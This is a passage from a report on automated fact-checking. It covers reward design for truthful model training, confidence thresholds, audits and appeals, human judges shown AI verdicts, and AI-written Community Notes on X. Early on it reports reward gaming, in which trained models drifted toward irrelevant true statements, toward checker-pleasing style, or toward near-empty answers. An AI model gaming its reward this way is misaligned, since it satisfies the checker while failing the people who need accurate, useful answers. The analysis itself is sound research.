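Claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the model learned to decline 55% of the questions. For every 100 questions, it gave about 44 fewer wrong answers and only about two fewer right ones. Its refusals were much better than those of the released KnowRL model, which lost most of its few right answers by refusing.

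The design may resist noise because it rarely penalizes a true claim. Suppose an answer with ten claims earns a reward only if the checker accepts every claim, and the checker's errors are independent. An entirely true answer earns (1 − r)¹⁰ on average, and an answer with one false claim earns a(1 − r)⁹. The training signal is the difference, J(1 − r)⁹, which even a moderate r almost eliminates. The table compares VeriScore's estimated error rates on biographies with invented rates for a checker that rejects a claim only if it finds a contradiction.

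| A claim passes if | a | r | J | Average reward, all ten claims true | Average reward, one claim false | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The evidence supports it | 3% | 32% | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Nothing contradicts it | 50% | 2% | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The second checker misses half of all false claims and has a lower J, but it gives a far larger gap when one error fails the whole answer. Failed searches also do less harm with this checker. If a search returns only irrelevant pages, every answer in the group gets a 1 and the model learns nothing, whereas a checker that requires supporting evidence would reject true claims.

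Padding doesn't raise the reward under this rule either, because an answer without contradictions already has the full reward and extra remarks can only put it at risk. True remarks also can't make up for an error elsewhere in the answer. Chen and colleagues tested variants of the rule to see which features mattered. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the model drifted towards true but less relevant statements. When the same checker gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, the model learned to write in the style that the checker rated more highly.

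The opposite danger is that the model says too little. An empty answer or "I don't know" contains no contradictions, so it earns the full reward. The reward doesn't prevent this, so Chen and colleagues rely on a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour. In one comparison, the model gave very short, uninformative answers with a KL coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.003. The right value probably varies, because the main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without losing much quality. They also stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the model kept its general skills partly because of when they stopped.

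False claims that no retrieved passage contradicts also go unpunished, such as invented details about an obscure person or new rumours like the one about sharks and vaccines. The way Chen and colleagues collected evidence may add to the problem. For each training question, they searched the web using a reference answer and kept up to ten pages. Those pages should contradict mistakes about the subject of the question, but probably not false claims about something else. Their tests of the trained model are stricter because they count a claim as wrong unless the evidence supports it, and the model still did better on them. Amatya and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

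Both kinds of reward also treat the retrieved documents as correct. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer that says George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. The retrieved document gives 1949 as the publication year, so the answer looks well supported, but he wrote the book in 1948. They trained a reward model to judge first whether each sentence agrees with the documents, then separately whether it is true. They report that using it in training improved correctness by up to 30%. But the reward model was still poor at finding false sentences, with an F1 score of 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a model that judged correctness directly.

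## Abstention, appeal and audit when verdicts have consequences

A checker that can abstain has to be right only about the claims it rules on. Debate organisers who want to score speakers can therefore count only high-confidence verdicts and leave the other claims undecided.

### Scoring only confident verdicts

A calibrated checker is right as often as its stated confidence implies, so 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Coverage is the share of claims on which it gives a verdict. Raising the minimum confidence required for a verdict lowers coverage, and also lowers the error rate if more confident verdicts are more often right.

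Suppose the organisers will tolerate errors in at most 5% of the verdicts they count. People label 1,000 claims not used to build the checker, and the organisers count the errors above each threshold. The last column gives the highest error rate compatible with that count at 95% confidence.

| Minimum confidence | Verdicts | Wrong | Error rate | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
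| 90% | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 700 | 28 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.7% |

The true error rate at the 80% threshold could exceed 5%, although the threshold looks acceptable. The organisers should choose 90%, even though this leaves half the claims undecided. They should also test the thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure, because trying many and keeping the most convenient one makes it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by chance. This method works even if the checker is badly calibrated, as long as higher confidence means fewer errors.

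If 95% of the claims are true, even a checker that accepts everything meets the 5% limit. The organisers therefore also need a limit on the false acceptance rate *a*, and enough labelled false claims to test whether the checker meets it.

*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes a checker that abstains in this way. It searches Wikipedia and writes 16 candidate answers to each claim, using different random selections of the passages it found. A smaller model scores the candidates against the evidence. A simple statistical formula, fitted on 10,000 labelled examples, then estimates the chance that the chosen answer is right. The checker answers "uncertain" if the evidence score is below 0.55 or that chance is below 60%.

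Dixit and Pandey measure confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. On FEVER, the full system scored 0.083 and was right on 84.7% of claims. Without the calibration step, it scored 0.161 and was right on 77.5%. Stating 77.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.174, so the uncalibrated confidence gave little information about which answers were right.

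These results don't show how many claims the system has to decline. "Uncertain" counts as a correct answer on FEVER claims that lack evidence, so 84.7% is not the system's accuracy on the claims it does decide. The paper also says that its table of coverage at different thresholds contains placeholder values. The published formula for the evidence score rewards passages that support the claim, even when the candidate answer is "false". If the program followed this formula exactly, almost every "false" would become "uncertain", so the program presumably differs.

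Dixit and Pandey also examined 250 errors. The most common cause was a failed search, usually one that returned a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. The system was more confident in these errors than in any other kind. A confidence threshold removes many doubtful verdicts, but it would probably keep a verdict based on a page about the wrong person.

### A clean audit

Once the checker is in use, people can audit a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose they examine 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen only 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. The audit therefore supports an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of verdicts, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%. (The two-sided Wilson interval used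 earlier is slightly more cautious and gives 1.3% for a clean audit of 300.)

The limit applies only to the population the sample came from. An audit of council debates in March can't be used to estimate the error rate in a national debate in October, and it may be a poor guide to the error rate for one speaker in the March debates. If a speaker made 2% of the claims, and half the verdicts on those claims were wrong but all the others were right, the overall error rate would be 1%, and the audit would still find no errors one time in twenty.

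If 90% of the claims are true, only about 30 of the 300 are false, so *a* could still be as high as 9.5% even if the audit finds no errors.

### Uneven abstention

Abstaining can bias a score even if every verdict is right. Suppose Alice and Bob, the two debaters from before, each make 100 claims. Alice often talks about local matters that few websites cover, so the checker finds no evidence for most of her true claims. Her false claims are mostly about national statistics, which are easy to refute.

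| | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True claims | 90 | 80 |
| False claims | 10 | 20 |
| Abstentions on true claims | 60 | 8 |
| Abstentions on false claims | 1 | 2 |
| Supported | 30 | 72 |
| Refuted | 9 | 18 |
| Supported, as a share of verdicts | 77% | 80% |
| Supported, as a share of all claims | 30% | 72% |

Alice is more truthful, but Bob does better on both scores. Leaving out abstentions is harmless only if the checker abstains equally often on a speaker's true and false claims, as it does with Bob. A stricter confidence threshold can widen the gap, because it adds abstentions where there is little evidence.

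The organisers can calculate the lowest and highest possible share of true claims for each person. If all of Alice's undecided claims were false, 30% of her claims would be true, and if all were true, 91% would be. Bob's range is 72% to 82%. The ranges overlap, so the organisers can't tell from the verdicts alone who was more truthful.

A small human check can settle the comparison between Alice and Bob. If someone researches 20 of Alice's 61 undecided claims, picked at random, and finds that all 20 are true, then at 95% confidence at least 54 of the 61 are true. That puts her share at 84% or more, which is above the highest possible share for Bob.

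### Appeals

Appeals let speakers correct some errors. Speakers know what they said and where they got it, so they are well placed to point out that the software transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", or that the checker missed a council report. But they have a reason to appeal only verdicts that hurt them, not those that wrongly rate their false claims as true.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the checker wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 true claims and wrongly accepts 20 of the 100 false ones. Suppose the speakers successfully appeal 60 of the 90 wrong rejections. The false rejection rate *r* falls from 10% to 3.3%, while the false acceptance rate *a* stays at 20%. If the speakers also appeal the 80 correct rejections and the reviewers mistakenly grant eight of those appeals, *a* rises to 28%. The checker and the reviewers have now accepted 898 claims, almost the same as the number of true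 ones, so the score looks excellent even though eight more false claims have been accepted. Rechecking only rejected answers in training can also increase the number of false answers accepted.

Opponents can contest claims the checker accepted, but they will pick the most damaging ones and may not know which of the others are false. A single chatbot answering questions has no opponent. People therefore need to audit a random sample of all accepted claims, including uncontested ones. In the example, a random sample of 100 of the checker's 830 original acceptances would have a 93% chance of including at least one of the 20 false claims.

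The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the error rate because it also depends on who appeals. If two speakers are equally truthful but only one has staff to contest verdicts, 60 successful appeals per 1,000 claims give that speaker a six-point advantage. Reviewing a random sample of every speaker's rejected claims would reveal errors that no one appealed. Unlike a speaker who appeals, the system that objects to a label in audit-then-score has no stake in the outcome.

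### When the error rates change

An error rate measured before scoring begins is based on claims by speakers who had no reason to think about the checker. Once a score matters to them, they may choose different claims, as the fact-checked Italian politicians did.

Such a shift can change *a* even if the checker stays the same. Suppose the checker accepts 5% of false claims about published statistics and 40% of false claims about private meetings. If 80% of the speakers' false claims are about statistics and the rest are about meetings, *a* is 12%. If speakers learn to make fewer false claims about statistics and that share drops to 30%, *a* rises to 29.5%.

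A speaker who starts naming the report behind each figure makes true claims easier to confirm, which lowers *r*, while one who adds vague qualifications makes claims harder to judge. Some people may also try to manipulate the checker, and a test run before scoring begins can't show how often they will succeed.

The checker also changes over time. Its provider may update the language model, and its search index takes in new pages every day, some of which may repeat the claims under review. The organisers can detect such changes by running the old and new versions on a fixed set of labelled claims. Suppose the new version changes 20 of 500 verdicts, 15 from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by only two points, but if the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

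The fixed set can't reveal changes in what speakers say, and it becomes easier as fact-checks of the old claims appear online. The organisers therefore also need fresh samples.

| When | What to measure again |
| --- | --- |
| Before a new model, prompt or search index goes into use | Old and new verdicts on the fixed set, and the error rate above the confidence threshold |
| Soon after scoring begins, and in every later scoring period | *a*, *r* and abstentions on true and false claims, in a fresh random sample for each speaker |
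| When speakers move to a new subject or language | The same quantities on the new material, and the share of claims that the extractor misses |
| After a sudden change in acceptances, abstentions or successful appeals | Error rates in a random sample of the affected claims |

If the error rates have changed, scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The organisers can correct each period's scores using that period's error rates, or run the new checker on the old claims and score both periods again.

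### Showing the verdict to a human judge

The organisers can show the verdicts to a human judge instead of calculating a score from them. The judge can overrule any verdict, but this protects speakers only if the judge notices when a verdict is wrong.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which called 18 of the 20 false headlines false but only three of the 20 true ones true. Of the other true headlines, it called four false and was unsure about 13.

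In one experiment, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in the true headlines it had called false dropped by about 13 percentage points. Belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by nine points, though there were only two of those. By contrast, fact-checks by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points. The ChatGPT model tested is long outdated, but the experiment shows that readers may not treat "unsure" as neutral.

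Later experiments used better checkers. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested a system in which copies of GPT-4o debate a claim using passages from Wikipedia. On 448 claims from Snopes, the system accepted 49 of 252 false claims and rejected 50 of 196 true ones. Participants then judged claims with no help, with the system's verdict and debate, with the Snopes article, or with both. The table shows how often participants were right.

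| Claims | No help | System | Snopes | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, system right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| False, system wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, system right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| True, system wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

A mistaken verdict lowered accuracy by about 17 points, roughly as much as a correct one raised it. The mistaken debate still did harm when an accurate Snopes article was shown beside it. Only 25 people took part in each condition, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

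Weighting the results by how often the system was right gives a rough estimate that participants would have judged about 65% of the 448 claims correctly without help and 73% with the system's verdicts as advice. Using the system's verdicts directly as scores would have been correct for 78%. The advice helped, but leaving the decision to people did not filter out the system's errors. The participants were ordinary readers without a search engine, so a trained judge who can look things up may do better.

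Readers respond to wrong verdicts even from a chatbot whose politics they don't share. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans questioned chatbots about political headlines. The chatbots used GPT 5.1 and either left-leaning or right-leaning news sources. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The table shows the average change in each of the two studies.

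| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Incorrect | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

The chatbot's political distance from the participant made little difference, though a distant chatbot raised trust somewhat less for true headlines that were also politically distant from the participant. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, whereas ChatGPT's uncertainty in the older experiment raised belief in false headlines. The wording and the explanation may account for some of this difference. A judge who sees an abstention should at least learn whether the search found nothing or the sources disagreed.

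Showing a judge arguments for both sides might reduce the influence of wrong verdicts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 people, half of whom held sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged COVID-19 claims before and after questioning either two GPT-4o advisers who argued opposite sides or one who argued for the right answer half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. The advantage of two advisers was clear among people with mainstream views, but among the sceptics it was only 4.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

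The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage because it was wrong half the time, and few people would use a fact-checker that unreliable. Based on the published counts, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for the falsehood. If those rates held, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would help judges more than the debate did. Opposing arguments therefore seem most useful for claims on which the checker is unreliable.

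All these experiments can show the effect of a verdict only because they include judgements made without it for comparison. Judges of a real debate can provide the same comparison by recording their opinion before they see the verdict. The organisers can then count how often a wrong verdict changed a correct opinion.

### AI-written notes on social media

X already combines AI-written fact-checks with human decisions in Community Notes. Volunteers rate short notes that correct posts or add context, and X shows a note publicly once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes but having only people rate them. X accepted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

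AI writers' share of notes soon grew. An early count by the Tow Center, reported by Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible to the public each day. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a single AI writer run by the Community Notes team wrote 52% of them. The paper comes from that team, so the 52% is the company's own figure.

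This AI writer abstains on almost all posts. Its largest feed contained about 683,000 posts in June. A first model dropped 83% of them as unlikely to get a helpful note. The writer drafted notes for about 77,000 posts, and further filters let through notes on only 8,981. Raters found a note helpful on 946 of those posts, or 10.5%. Another model tracks incoming ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

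Each of these steps aims for notes that raters will find helpful, which are not necessarily accurate. Every AI writer's daily quota also depends on its ratings. X subtracts the number of unhelpful notes from the number of helpful ones and divides by the total. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Miller and colleagues give no error rate for AI-written notes. They cite a study in which 97% of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were accurate, but it predates the AI writers. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* reports that raters may keep even an accurate, neutral note from being published.

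Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of X posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI notes better ratings on average. But 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes came later and collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises.

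Relying on one writer risks repeating the same errors across many notes. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note in June, no human had proposed a note, so raters had no human-written alternative to compare. Indicator, a publication that also counted AI-written notes, warns that a tiny group of people now has much of the power that Community Notes was supposed to give to users.

NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of 189 posts on X that repeated false claims about the 2026 midterm elections, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Requiring agreement between opposing raters may keep bad notes out, but it leaves many partisan claims unanswered. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that people may take a false post to be true when it has no label.

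Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and is testing community notes in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. Professional fact-checks on Meta's platforms could reduce a post's reach and bar it from advertising, but a note does neither. Meta's Oversight Board concluded that delays and the small number of published notes cast doubt on how much notes can do against harmful misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation*. Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months of the American programme. Over the same period, professional fact-checks in the EU led to labels on about 35 million Facebook posts. The two figures are not directly comparable because one fact-check can label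 many posts.
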